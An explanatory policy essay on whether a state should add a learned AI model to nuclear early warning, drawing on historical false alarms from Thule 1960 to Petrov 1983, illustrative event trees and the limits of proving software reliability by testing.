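# Deciding whether to use AI in nuclear command and control when the risks cannot be quantified

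## Nuclear command and control, the places where AI could enter it, and deep uncertainty

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state's leaders learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass on their orders. The United States and Russia run large networks that date from the Cold War, with hundreds of parts on the ground, in the air and in space. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), describes China's system as simpler and newer, and India's and Pakistan's as more centralised. The United States is now replacing much of its old equipment, and each replacement involves a choice about which tasks, if any, to give to artificial intelligence.

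*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes two rules that U.S. planners apply to NC3. Positive control means the weapons must always work as the president orders, and negative control means they must never work without the president's order. A launch that a president ordered because of a false warning would satisfy both rules, and much of the worry about AI in early warning concerns that case.

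### The five functions

John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, distinguishes the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons from the equipment and people that make it possible. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he lists the five functions that U.S. doctrine assigns to nuclear command and control. Saltini and colleagues describe many of the systems that perform these functions. They also suggest uses for AI, as do Hays and, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025).

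| Function | What it covers | Systems that carry it out | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces | Automated reports on which forces are ready | Predicting equipment failures |
| Planning | Writing and changing plans for nuclear use | Prepared strike options, targeting databases | Generating and re-ranking options as intelligence changes |
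| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Infrared satellites, ground radars, aircraft, intelligence feeds | Fusing sensor data, telling missiles from decoys and debris |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on nuclear use | Command centres, secure conference lines, decision-assistance software | Modelling an adversary's reactions, proposing courses of action |
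| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop or disable weapons | Coded orders, the radio and satellite links that carry them, electronic locks on weapons | Rerouting messages around jamming, checking that orders are authentic |

Saltini and colleagues expect AI to matter most in warning and decision support, followed by targeting. AI decision support here means AI that gives assessments or options to people who keep the authority to decide.

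The boundary of the system is hard to draw. Most NC3 equipment serves conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, and the U.S. Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Shanahan points out that a much larger number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into these systems. AI that a government buys for conventional war can therefore affect a nuclear decision even if no one approved it for that purpose.

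### From a sensor to an order

Hays expects the first sign of a ballistic missile launch to come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of the rocket's engine. The United States requires detection by at least two independent kinds of sensor for an alert, so ground radars or aircraft have to confirm what the satellites pick up. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the short routes over the pole. These radars cannot detect a missile below the horizon, so they can confirm a launch only after the missile has climbed above it.

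Software compares the readings with preset thresholds and sends an alert to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers check it against other data. A series of conferences follows over secure lines, beginning with an assessment of the warning. If the signs still point to a launch, a missile attack conference coordinates the response among the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and U.S. Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces. A president who decides to strike proves his identity with codes from a card and selects an option. The command centre sends the order as a short encrypted message over several channels at once, and the launch crews verify it before they act.

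All of this has to happen before the incoming missiles arrive. According to Hays, warning time can be as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for some submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons.

The deadline is tightest under launch on warning, which means launching missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. A leader who wants missiles to leave their silos before the silos are hit must finish every step in time, and nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental missile after launch. A leader prepared to absorb the first strike and retaliate with surviving submarines has longer to find out whether the attack is real. The United States deliberately keeps its intentions unclear. According to Hays, its operational plans contain elements of launching on warning, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the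 whole attack.

Suppose a nuclear-armed state is considering a "fusion model", an AI model that takes in satellite, radar and intelligence data and gives warning officers a single assessment of whether an attack is under way, with a confidence score. In this example, where all the numbers are illustrative, the incoming missiles would arrive in 25 minutes. Detection, confirmation and the officers' assessment take 10 minutes, convening the leaders takes 4, and sending the order and launching takes 5, which leaves the leader 6 minutes to decide. If the fusion model cuts detection, confirmation and assessment from 10 minutes to 7, the leader has 9 minutes to decide.

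Hays writes that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so leave time for longer discussion among more people. This benefit depends on the assessment being right, and past false alarms give some reason to doubt any warning system's assessments. It also depends on leaders using the extra minutes to deliberate, when they could equally well launch sooner.

### How a learned model differs from programmed software

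Computers were already used in this role in the 1950s, when the American SAGE air-defence network processed radar data, and by the 1970s satellites automatically recognised missile plumes. Programmers write the rules in conventional software like this. A warning program might raise an alert when a heat source passes a certain brightness and the object follows a ballistic path. An engineer can read such a rule, test it at its limits and predict what the program will do.

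A machine-learning model contains no such list of rules. Its developers collect examples, such as sensor records labeled to show which ones recorded missiles, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. In deep learning these numbers sit in many layers, and an engineer can learn little from them about why the model gave a particular answer. Mishra and Reiner note that, for nuclear use, security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could follow, predict and verify. A trained model may well return the same answer every time it receives the same data, but nobody can work out from its internal numbers what it will do with data of a new kind.

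Such a model can fail badly on inputs unlike those it was trained on. This matters for early warning because armed forces have records of many test flights and space launches but none of a large nuclear attack, which has never happened. Developers can fill the gap with simulations, but the model's performance then depends on how closely those simulations resemble a real attack. An adversary can also deliberately create unfamiliar inputs or tamper with the training data.

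Programmed rules can also be wrong about an unforeseen attack, but engineers can find out more beforehand about how they will behave than they can with AI. The infrared satellites in the U.S. warning system have passed a formal certification meant to ensure that they perform exactly as intended, even in a crisis. Hays argues that this practice, designed for closed systems, is already strained by new networks that mix military and commercial satellites. He treats it as an open question how to assure nuclear safety when AI is used in the data fusion.

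### What is publicly known about actual use

Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 differ on how far AI has already entered NC3. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues judged it highly likely that cutting-edge AI was being integrated. That September, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought indirect integration through neighbouring systems was almost certain. In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with some progress on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. In September 2026, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that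 AI was already moving into uses across the nuclear enterprise, including targeting and decision support.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Shanahan's statement is about NC3 itself and what governments intend. Williams includes everything that supports nuclear forces, including the intelligence work where Shanahan also expects AI to be used. People also use "AI" to mean different things. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based missile-warning software as AI, so their claim that AI has been integral to nuclear operations for decades is true by their definition but is not evidence about learned models.

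Saltini and colleagues infer their claim about advanced systems from Strategic Command's statements that AI is central to modernisation, and from arrangements under which U.S. nuclear-weapons laboratories test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The statements are good evidence of intent, and they fit poorly with Shanahan's view that no such intent is visible. The laboratory tests are weaker evidence, because trying out a language model on research problems is very different from connecting it to a warning centre.

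Most of the systems that public sources name are close to the warning function. NORAD, the U.S.-Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the U.S. Space Force to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. Agahi describes the existing warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting incoming data.

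A Pentagon call for bids from September 2026 is the closest match to the invented fusion model. The system described in the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Its alerts should include confidence scores and support human analysts or "automated workflows". Bidders should show significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The call concerns missile threats in general. A purchase would not by itself put the software into nuclear warning, but it would bring it close, because several of the same radars serve both missile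 defence and nuclear warning.

AI could also enter nuclear decisions through software that predicts what an adversary is about to do. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article from June 2026, describes the firm Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) were accurate. But an average over thousands of assorted predictions is very weak evidence of how well the product would predict something as rare as preparations for a nuclear launch.

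On this evidence, AI probably already affects some of the information that reaches nuclear decision-makers, at least in the United States. There is much less public evidence of a learned model inside the formal chain from warning to order, but because of secrecy, the lack of evidence proves little. Even less is publicly known about Russia, China and the other nuclear states.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

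To decide by calculation, a government would need to know how much the fusion model raises or lowers the chance of nuclear war. Whether it can get that number depends on the kind of uncertainty it faces.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people know the probabilities, either from the structure of the situation or from long records. A motor insurer, for example, can predict fairly closely how many of its customers will crash this year, though not which ones. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others for anyone to work out a frequency. Someone who opens the first restaurant in a small town can list what might happen and may have a strong hunch, but has no record of similar openings from which to calculate the odds.

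*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, describes a harder situation called deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model of how the system works, or the value of the outcomes. For example, a town might have to decide whether to build a sea wall to last a century when its advisers have rival models of how the coast will change and no probabilities they all trust, and its residents disagree about what a beach is worth compared with a row of houses.

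The fusion model involves all three. Maintenance logs can supply the failure rate of a radar component, so its failure is a risk in Knight's sense. The model's error rate on a type of launch nobody has seen is uncertain in Knight's sense. The model's effect on the chance of nuclear war is deeply uncertain, because it depends on how officers under stress treat a high-confidence score, what a leader does with three more minutes, and how a rival behaves on learning that the model exists. Specialists have no agreed model of these things. Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture the whole U.S. system in a real crisis. Officials may also disagree about values, such as how many extra false alarms to accept for a smaller chance of missing a real attack.

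Some decision theorists deny that Knight's distinction matters, because they think a person's willingness to bet always reveals a probability. Officials could state their odds, as this view suggests, and doing so might be useful. But two careful officials might give odds that differ a thousandfold, and there will be too few nuclear crises to show which of them was closer.

The state in the example must still choose whether to show the fusion model's assessments to its warning officers, limit the model to a lesser task, or keep it out. Keeping the present warning system also carries risks that the state cannot fully measure. The state must therefore decide whether being unable to quantify the risks is itself a reason for restraint, which here means declining, delaying or limiting a use of AI that is technically available.

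## Comparing the proposed use with the system it would replace

How an AI model for early warning affects the likelihood of nuclear war depends on what would do the same job without it. The state in the example therefore has to start by writing down exactly what the model would do, who would see its output, what those people could do with that output and how quickly, and what would happen if the state did not adopt the model.

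The details of a proposed use matter because the same software can be used in several different ways. Under the Pentagon's call for bids, for example, alerts may go to analysts who check each one, to operators who only supervise, or directly to other machines. According to Military Times, the developers must supply links that let the software drive automated command-and-control steps. An analyst who receives a false alert loses a few minutes checking it. If the software sends the same alert to another program, that program might act on it before anyone has read it.

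### The fusion model in detail

In the invented example, the officers on shift in the warning centre see the fusion model's single estimate of the probability of an attack alongside their existing separate sensor displays. They can dismiss a warning or call a conference of senior commanders, but they cannot order a launch. The leader hears their assessment and, in practice, probably the model's estimate too.

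Without the model, the officers would compare the displays themselves, with help from conventional software. The state could instead spend the money on better conventional software, extra sensors or more training. So it has at least three options to compare: the present system, the present system with ordinary improvements, and the present system with the fusion model.

### Marks of a lower-risk use

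Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists six features of a lower-risk use of AI in the nuclear field. In such a use, mistakes have small consequences. Companies are pursuing something similar, so the armed forces can learn from their experience. People have enough time to review the output and a clear correct answer to check it against. If the AI fails, the rest of the system can keep working, and there is some independent way to limit the worst results.

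Lin's example of a low-stakes use is predictive maintenance, in which AI forecasts which parts are about to fail. The table applies his marks to that use, the fusion model, and a system that would launch missiles automatically on warning. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a launch, but the case is a useful extreme.

| Mark | Predictive maintenance | Early-warning fusion | Automated launch |
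|---|---|---|---|
| Small stakes | Usually: a crew replaces a part too early or too late | No: a false warning could contribute to a nuclear launch | No |
| Commercial use elsewhere | Yes, for many kinds of machinery | Partly: companies fuse sensor data, but not to detect nuclear attacks | No |
| Time for human review | Hours or days | Minutes | None |
| Clear evaluation criteria | Yes: engineers can inspect the part | Partly: there are records of missile tests but none of a large attack | No: nobody can test the decision against real cases |
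| Isolation on failure | Yes: crews return to fixed schedules | Only if officers keep the separate displays and stay practised with them | No: the AI is the function |
| Means of mitigation | Yes: inspections and spare parts | Partly: other sensors and several conferences stand before an order | Almost none once a missile has left |

Lin points out that the marks have no common scale, and advises policymakers to consider how many a use has. Counting works well when a use has almost all of the marks or almost none. It works less well for the fusion model, because the stakes could outweigh everything else, including any amount of commercial experience. The marks also leave out benefits, so a use with all six might not be worth the money, and one that lacks several might still be better than the system it replaces.

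These questions are perhaps most useful as a guide to design. For example, the state's ability to isolate the fusion model depends on whether it keeps the old displays and makes officers train without the model. A contractor could affect this without changing the model itself.

### False alarms in the present system

The fusion model would replace a procedure that already produces many false indications of attack. In 1980 two U.S. senators investigated the American warning system after a series of false alerts. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains that various natural events on the ground and in the atmosphere look like missile launches to an infrared satellite. Engineers cannot simply make the satellites less sensitive, because the satellites might then miss a real launch.

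Between January 1979 and June 1980, command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors. They held another 147 about possible threats to North America, or nearly two a week. Only four warnings reached the next stage, a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. Nobody had ever convened the last stage, which brings in the president. Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had caught the machines' mistakes and that the system as a whole had worked. Individual cases better show how people caught them and whether a model would have helped.

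On 5 October 1960, the new early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright 2015) puts the reported certainty at 99.9 percent. The radar was receiving echoes from the rising moon. Accounts of the reaction differ. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on runways. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, reports that people quickly realized the alarm was false.

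Scientists fixed the problem within weeks, but Wright stresses that nobody had considered it when designing the system and that it came to light only once the radar was in use. A learned model would probably have done no better. Before that October, engineers would have had no moon echoes to train it on unless somebody had thought of the moon, and then they could have written an ordinary rule. The 99.9 percent figure is also a reason to be wary of confidence scores. It presumably measured how well the echoes matched what the designers expected of an attack, so it left out the chance that the designers had overlooked something.

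A less famous alarm, on 3 October 1979, is a better argument for AI. At four that morning, Colonel William Odom, a military aide in the White House, joined a threat assessment conference. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a missile from a submarine would land off Oregon. Odom (1979) describes the conference in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The duty officer should technically have called in Brzezinski and the secretary of defense, but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "chilling" to wonder how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to be left.

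Hart and Goldwater identify the object as part of a rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. A model with access to all three radars and a catalogue of objects in orbit might have worked that out in seconds. A conventional program with the same catalogue might have done the same, though a learned model could have an advantage if the radar track was short or noisy.

### The alarm of November 1979

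Five weeks later, on 9 November, the computers at NORAD wrongly showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to an account by Robert Gates, a later secretary of defense, quoted by the National Security Archive, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that 250 missiles were on their way, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems had detected no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him.

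The usual explanation, which the Union of Concerned Scientists also gives, is that a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a live computer. The National Security Archive calls this story a distortion. It says that software simulating an attack for a test got onto the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain, and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

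Lin argues that an AI model integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported this as a real attack. A realistic exercise contains all the data that a real attack would produce, so a model that saw only the data could not have told the two apart. Somebody had to check where the data came from. This argument holds whether the cause was a tape or test software.

Whether a fusion model would have failed in this case depends on where it got its data. The simulated attack was in NORAD's computers, while the satellites and radars were detecting nothing. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the warning centre found this out by contacting the radar sites. Hart and Goldwater describe a system in which the satellites and one type of radar send their data directly to the other command posts as well as to NORAD.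 A model that received only NORAD's processed data would have failed just as Lin describes. If it had also received the direct feeds, it would have had two contradictory sets of data, and it might have raised the alarm or dismissed it, depending on its training.

Even a model with direct feeds could have made things worse by reducing the contradiction to a single number. If it had put the chance of an attack at a hypothetical 60 percent, an officer might have read this as ambiguous evidence of an attack. One display full of missiles beside an empty one would have suggested a computer fault. The fusion model should therefore show officers when its sources conflict, as well as its overall estimate.

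In June 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment produced a similar contradiction by putting the digit 2 at random into messages that should have shown zero missiles. Officers at the bomber command and in the Pentagon received different numbers, in no sensible order, while the sensors showed nothing. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, but also describe an air of confusion afterwards. They doubted whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with a computer fault.

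NORAD responded with conventional repairs. It added automatic checks for corrupted messages and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report with the numbers set to zero. It also opened a separate facility for testing software, which addressed one likely cause of the November 1979 failure.

### Petrov's alarm

People cite the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 more often than any other as a reason to keep AI out of nuclear warning. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes how a new Soviet system reported five American intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five, and he knew that the system had had little testing. He decided that the alarm was false and did not report an attack. Sunlight passing through clouds had triggered the alarm.

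The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes further and credits Petrov, the doubting officer, with stopping a nuclear launch on his own. This is probably too strong, because his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond to a report of an attack, though they might well have believed it. A speech published by the National Security Archive (2018) shows that the KGB's main objective since 1981 had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The World also describes an American intelligence review, which concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on "a hair trigger".

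A model trained on many examples of sunlight on clouds would probably have rejected the signal Petrov received, but a new satellite system has few such examples. Petrov's most important reason for doubting the signal concerned the purpose of an attack, and Lin considers AI poorly suited to judging intent. Developers could have built in the assumption that attacks are large, but this would have made the model more likely to miss a small real attack, a weakness that Petrov's own reasoning shared.

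The fusion model also takes in intelligence reports, which could have made the 1983 error worse. Soviet intelligence was then looking for signs of an American first strike, and a model that combined those reports with the false satellite warning might have rated an attack as more likely. Officers can make this mistake too, and tension affects how they read a warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes some of the scepticism about the November 1979 warning to low tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, although the National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult.

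### Faster answers and more time

Advocates of AI in early warning expect it to resolve conflicting signals faster and give leaders more time. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and could recognize when unusual readings come from a faulty sensor. Hart and Goldwater describe satellite data already going through such a signature comparison in 1980. A learned model might do it better, but its developers would have to show how much better. Checking the sensors would not have helped in June 1980, when the fault was in the equipment that passed on the results.

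Speed is most clearly useful when the conclusion is that there is no attack. If a model could have identified the falling rocket in October 1979 within seconds, Odom would not have had to join a conference. When the conclusion is that an attack is under way, it matters more which steps were shortened to save time.

In the fusion example, the model cuts detection, confirmation and assessment from 10 minutes to 7 (all times are illustrative). Suppose detecting the launch and waiting for the radars to confirm it take 6 of the 10 minutes, and the officers' assessment takes the other 4. The model cannot shorten the wait for the radars, because they cannot detect the missiles until they rise above the radar horizon. It can therefore save 3 minutes only if the officers cut their assessment to 1 minute, or if it reports before the radars have confirmed the launch.

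If the officers take 1 minute, the leader gains the 3 minutes they lose. This may be a bad trade, because the officers are the ones who can call a radar site or notice that two displays disagree. If the model instead reports before the radars do, the state gives up the check that a second kind of sensor provides.

The state could also let the officers keep their 4 minutes and use the model as an additional check. The leader would then gain no time, but the officers might make fewer mistakes. So the state may not get both claimed benefits in full, and a proposal should specify which one the model is for.

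*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the U.S. State Department, lists more time for leaders among the possible benefits of AI and less time for decisions among its risks. In the fusion example, both could happen at once, to different people. Messmer also expects leaders to gain time, but warns that a model may misread signals in a nuclear crisis because there is little data from past crises to train it on. Peacetime tests could therefore overstate both the speed and the accuracy that the state would get in a crisis.

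### Comparing like with like

People who argue about whether AI belongs in nuclear command often have different uses in mind. Lin calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a caricature, and notes that nobody objects when a word processor completes an officer's sentence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* finds that the implications "vary dramatically" between uses. It advises states to avoid automated retaliation but rates AI for decision support as relatively low-risk and probably stabilising.

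Lin is warier of some decision support, especially AI that recommends courses of action. The difference may arise partly because "decision support" covers both a program that lists which radars are working and one that reports to a president that an attack is 95 percent certain. A state that approved "decision support" in general would be approving both.

A warning system has to work with whoever is on shift, though critics of AI sometimes compare it with a perfect human. Petrov judged well, but another officer might have passed the alarm on. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. McDonnell and colleagues assume that nuclear use is most likely to result from a major conventional war, and none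 of these alarms happened during a war between the nuclear powers. The officers' success is evidence for the present system, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do in wartime.

The state in the example should assume that its fusion model will make errors. The officers who use it will be as tired as they are now, and they may accept its output without enough checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Advocates sometimes compare these fallible officers with a perfect machine. In its call for bids, for example, the Pentagon asks for software that finds patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", but nobody has yet shown that a product meets this requirement.

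The comparison should also include what the state could do without AI. Conventional repairs fixed the problems with moon echoes and corrupted messages, so the fusion model has to do better than the present system would with further repairs of that kind. Lin adds that the danger of a false warning depends on a state's forces as well as its software. A state that gave up its silo-based missiles would have less reason to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous, whether or not AI caused it.

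## Estimating the risk, and finding where the numbers stop

The state in the example could compare the fusion model with the alternatives most easily if it had, for each option, a yearly probability of launching nuclear weapons by mistake. Engineers estimate the probability of serious accidents for nuclear reactors and aircraft, and some analysts think governments should require similar estimates for nuclear command.

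### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that nuclear-armed states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, for example less than 1 in 10,000,000 per year. A state could then use any combination of AI and ordinary software if it could show that the probability stayed below this limit.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power in the United States. Regulators used to prescribe safety features, such as backup systems for the accidents they foresaw, without asking how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by mapping the sequences of failures that lead to it and multiplying their probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used this method more after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.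 By 1986 it had set a benchmark that large releases of radioactive material should occur less than once per 1,000,000 years of reactor operation, on average. The commission compares this kind of rule to requiring that a skydiver's parachute open above 5,000 feet, without specifying whether to use a rip cord or an automatic device.

Saltini and Pan think a rule about outcomes suits nuclear command because states will probably use AI in different ways, and because a list of required safeguards would be hard to verify and soon out of date. Such a rule also applies to old equipment, so states have no reason under it to prefer a system just because it is familiar.

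The proposed ceiling of 1 in 10,000,000 is an example, given without a derivation. It is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, but a nuclear war could do far more than ten times the damage of a reactor accident, so someone who accepts the benchmark might want a much lower ceiling. The ceiling covers only mistaken launches. A state could meet it by disconnecting its missiles, but they would then fail to launch when the president ordered it, so the state would need a second limit for that kind of failure.

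Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, can conflict with the ceiling. A change that raised the yearly risk from 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 20,000,000 would meet the ceiling while making the system less safe. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, halving it would make the system much safer but still leave it above the ceiling. A state should choose between the two tests based on how risky its present system is.

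### An event tree for the fusion model

An event tree starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. In Saltini and Pan's example, the fault is a hallucination, in which an AI model reports a threat that does not exist. Redundant systems may correct the data, and if they don't, operators may check the original readings. If both safeguards fail, the false report becomes a basis for strike recommendations.

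The table applies a tree like this to the fusion model. All the numbers are illustrative. In the first column, each safeguard has its own sources of information, and in the second, the officers and leaders all rely on the fusion model's display.

| Step | Separate safeguards | One shared AI display |
|---|---|---|
| False threat reports per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that redundant systems miss the error | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
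| Chance that the officers then miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that the leaders then act on it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of a mistaken launch per year | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Multiplying down the first column gives exactly the suggested ceiling. The second column gives a result 500 times higher, although the fusion model makes no more errors than in the first.

Each column follows a single kind of fault. Saltini and Pan would add up the risks from all the faults that could start such a sequence, so if there were ten faults, their risks would have to average less than 1 in 100,000,000. Analysts can include only the faults they have thought of. An analyst working before the Thule alarm of 1960 would probably not have drawn a branch for the rising moon, and a missing branch adds nothing to the total. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and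 Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that Congress requested, warns that leaving out scenarios makes a risk look smaller than it is.

American records give some idea of realistic numbers. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses counts from 1977 to 1983 of missile display conferences, at which operators investigate a possible attack reported by one sensor system. There were 999 conferences, between 43 and 255 a year, and six led to a threat assessment conference with senior commanders. That is about 143 false warnings a year, rather than the one the tree assumes, and the first checks let through about 1 in 170 of them, rather than 1 in 1,000.

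About 0.86 false warnings a year therefore reached the senior commanders. If the two later safeguards each failed 1 time in 100, as in the first column, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 1 in 12,000 per year. The equipment has changed since then, and the 1 in 100 failure rate is still invented. But a state that wants to claim an annual risk of 1 in 10,000,000 has to explain which of its safeguards are so much better than those of 1980.

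### When one fault defeats several safeguards

The chance that two safeguards both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. Analysts often use the second safeguard's ordinary failure rate instead, which is correct only if the two fail independently. In the table's second column, the officers miss half of the errors that reach them because they are checking the display that is wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that were assumed to fail independently.

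Software engineers once hoped to achieve very high reliability by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking the majority result. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, shows how much this depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

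The best-known test of the assumption that versions fail independently is an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe. It compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07 percent of them, but the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers found the same, though the experiments' credibility was debated to some extent. Butler and Finelli think it reasonable to assume that well-separated hardware wears out independently, but they see no such grounds for assuming that design errors are independent, since these come from human reasoning.

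Learned models may well have the same problem. If two contractors train warning models on the same simulated attacks, both models could fail on an attack that the simulation got wrong. Buying a second model would then add less protection than you would expect from its test results.

The tree is useful even though its numbers are invented. If the state made the fusion model ten times more accurate but left everyone dependent on its display, it would recover a factor of 10 out of the 500. It would gain more by keeping a separate route from the sensors to the officers and making sure the officers used it.

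### How much testing can prove

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in any one trial. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it does get through them all, a tester can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, any *p* that would make this chance less than 0.05, which leaves only failure rates below about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

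The state would need about 30 million years of operation without a mistaken launch to show in this way that a whole system's risk is below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Barrett and colleagues do a similar calculation using the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which passed without an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and get an upper limit of about 8 percent on the yearly probability of such a war. This limit is very weak, and each further year without one lowers it only slightly.

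Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion for software in aircraft and other life-critical machines. A common requirement is a failure probability of 1 in a billion over ten hours, which is about nine times less strict than the suggested launch ceiling when both are expressed per hour. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, for one copy of such a program to fail, and 114 years for a failure among 10,000 copies. Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough either, because the last few faults appear so rarely. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood also concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

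Probabilistic risk assessment has the advantage that nobody has to test the whole system at once. In the event tree, testers could support the figure of 1 in 1,000 with about 3,000 failure-free trials of the redundant systems, and each figure of 1 in 100 with about 300. Running that many trials is feasible. But multiplying the figures is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and independence is as hard to test as a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli give the example of two versions that would fail together once in 10 billion hours if they were independent, but in fact do so once in 10 million. A tester could run them for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure.

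Records of real crises are also too short to establish even the modest figures. From 1977 to 1983, six false warnings reached a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference with the president. Six successes in six trials rule out only failure rates above 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The officers' failure rate was probably much lower, but the evidence for that is in the details of how they handled each alarm.

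The argument about testing time has an important exception for programs that rarely receive inputs. Butler and Finelli focused on programs that receive about ten inputs a second. They calculate that if a program received one input a day, and testers could run each test in a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough for the 1-in-a-billion requirement. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The fusion model would process data continuously, but serious alarms would be rare, and its developers could replay millions of simulated alarms in a few months.

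They could not show that the simulated alarms resemble the real ones. The 3/*n* limit applies only if the tests come from the same mix of situations that the system will meet in use. Engineers could have tested the Thule radar against millions of simulated skies and found nothing wrong if none of those skies included the moon. For the fusion model, this is a more serious obstacle than the length of the tests.

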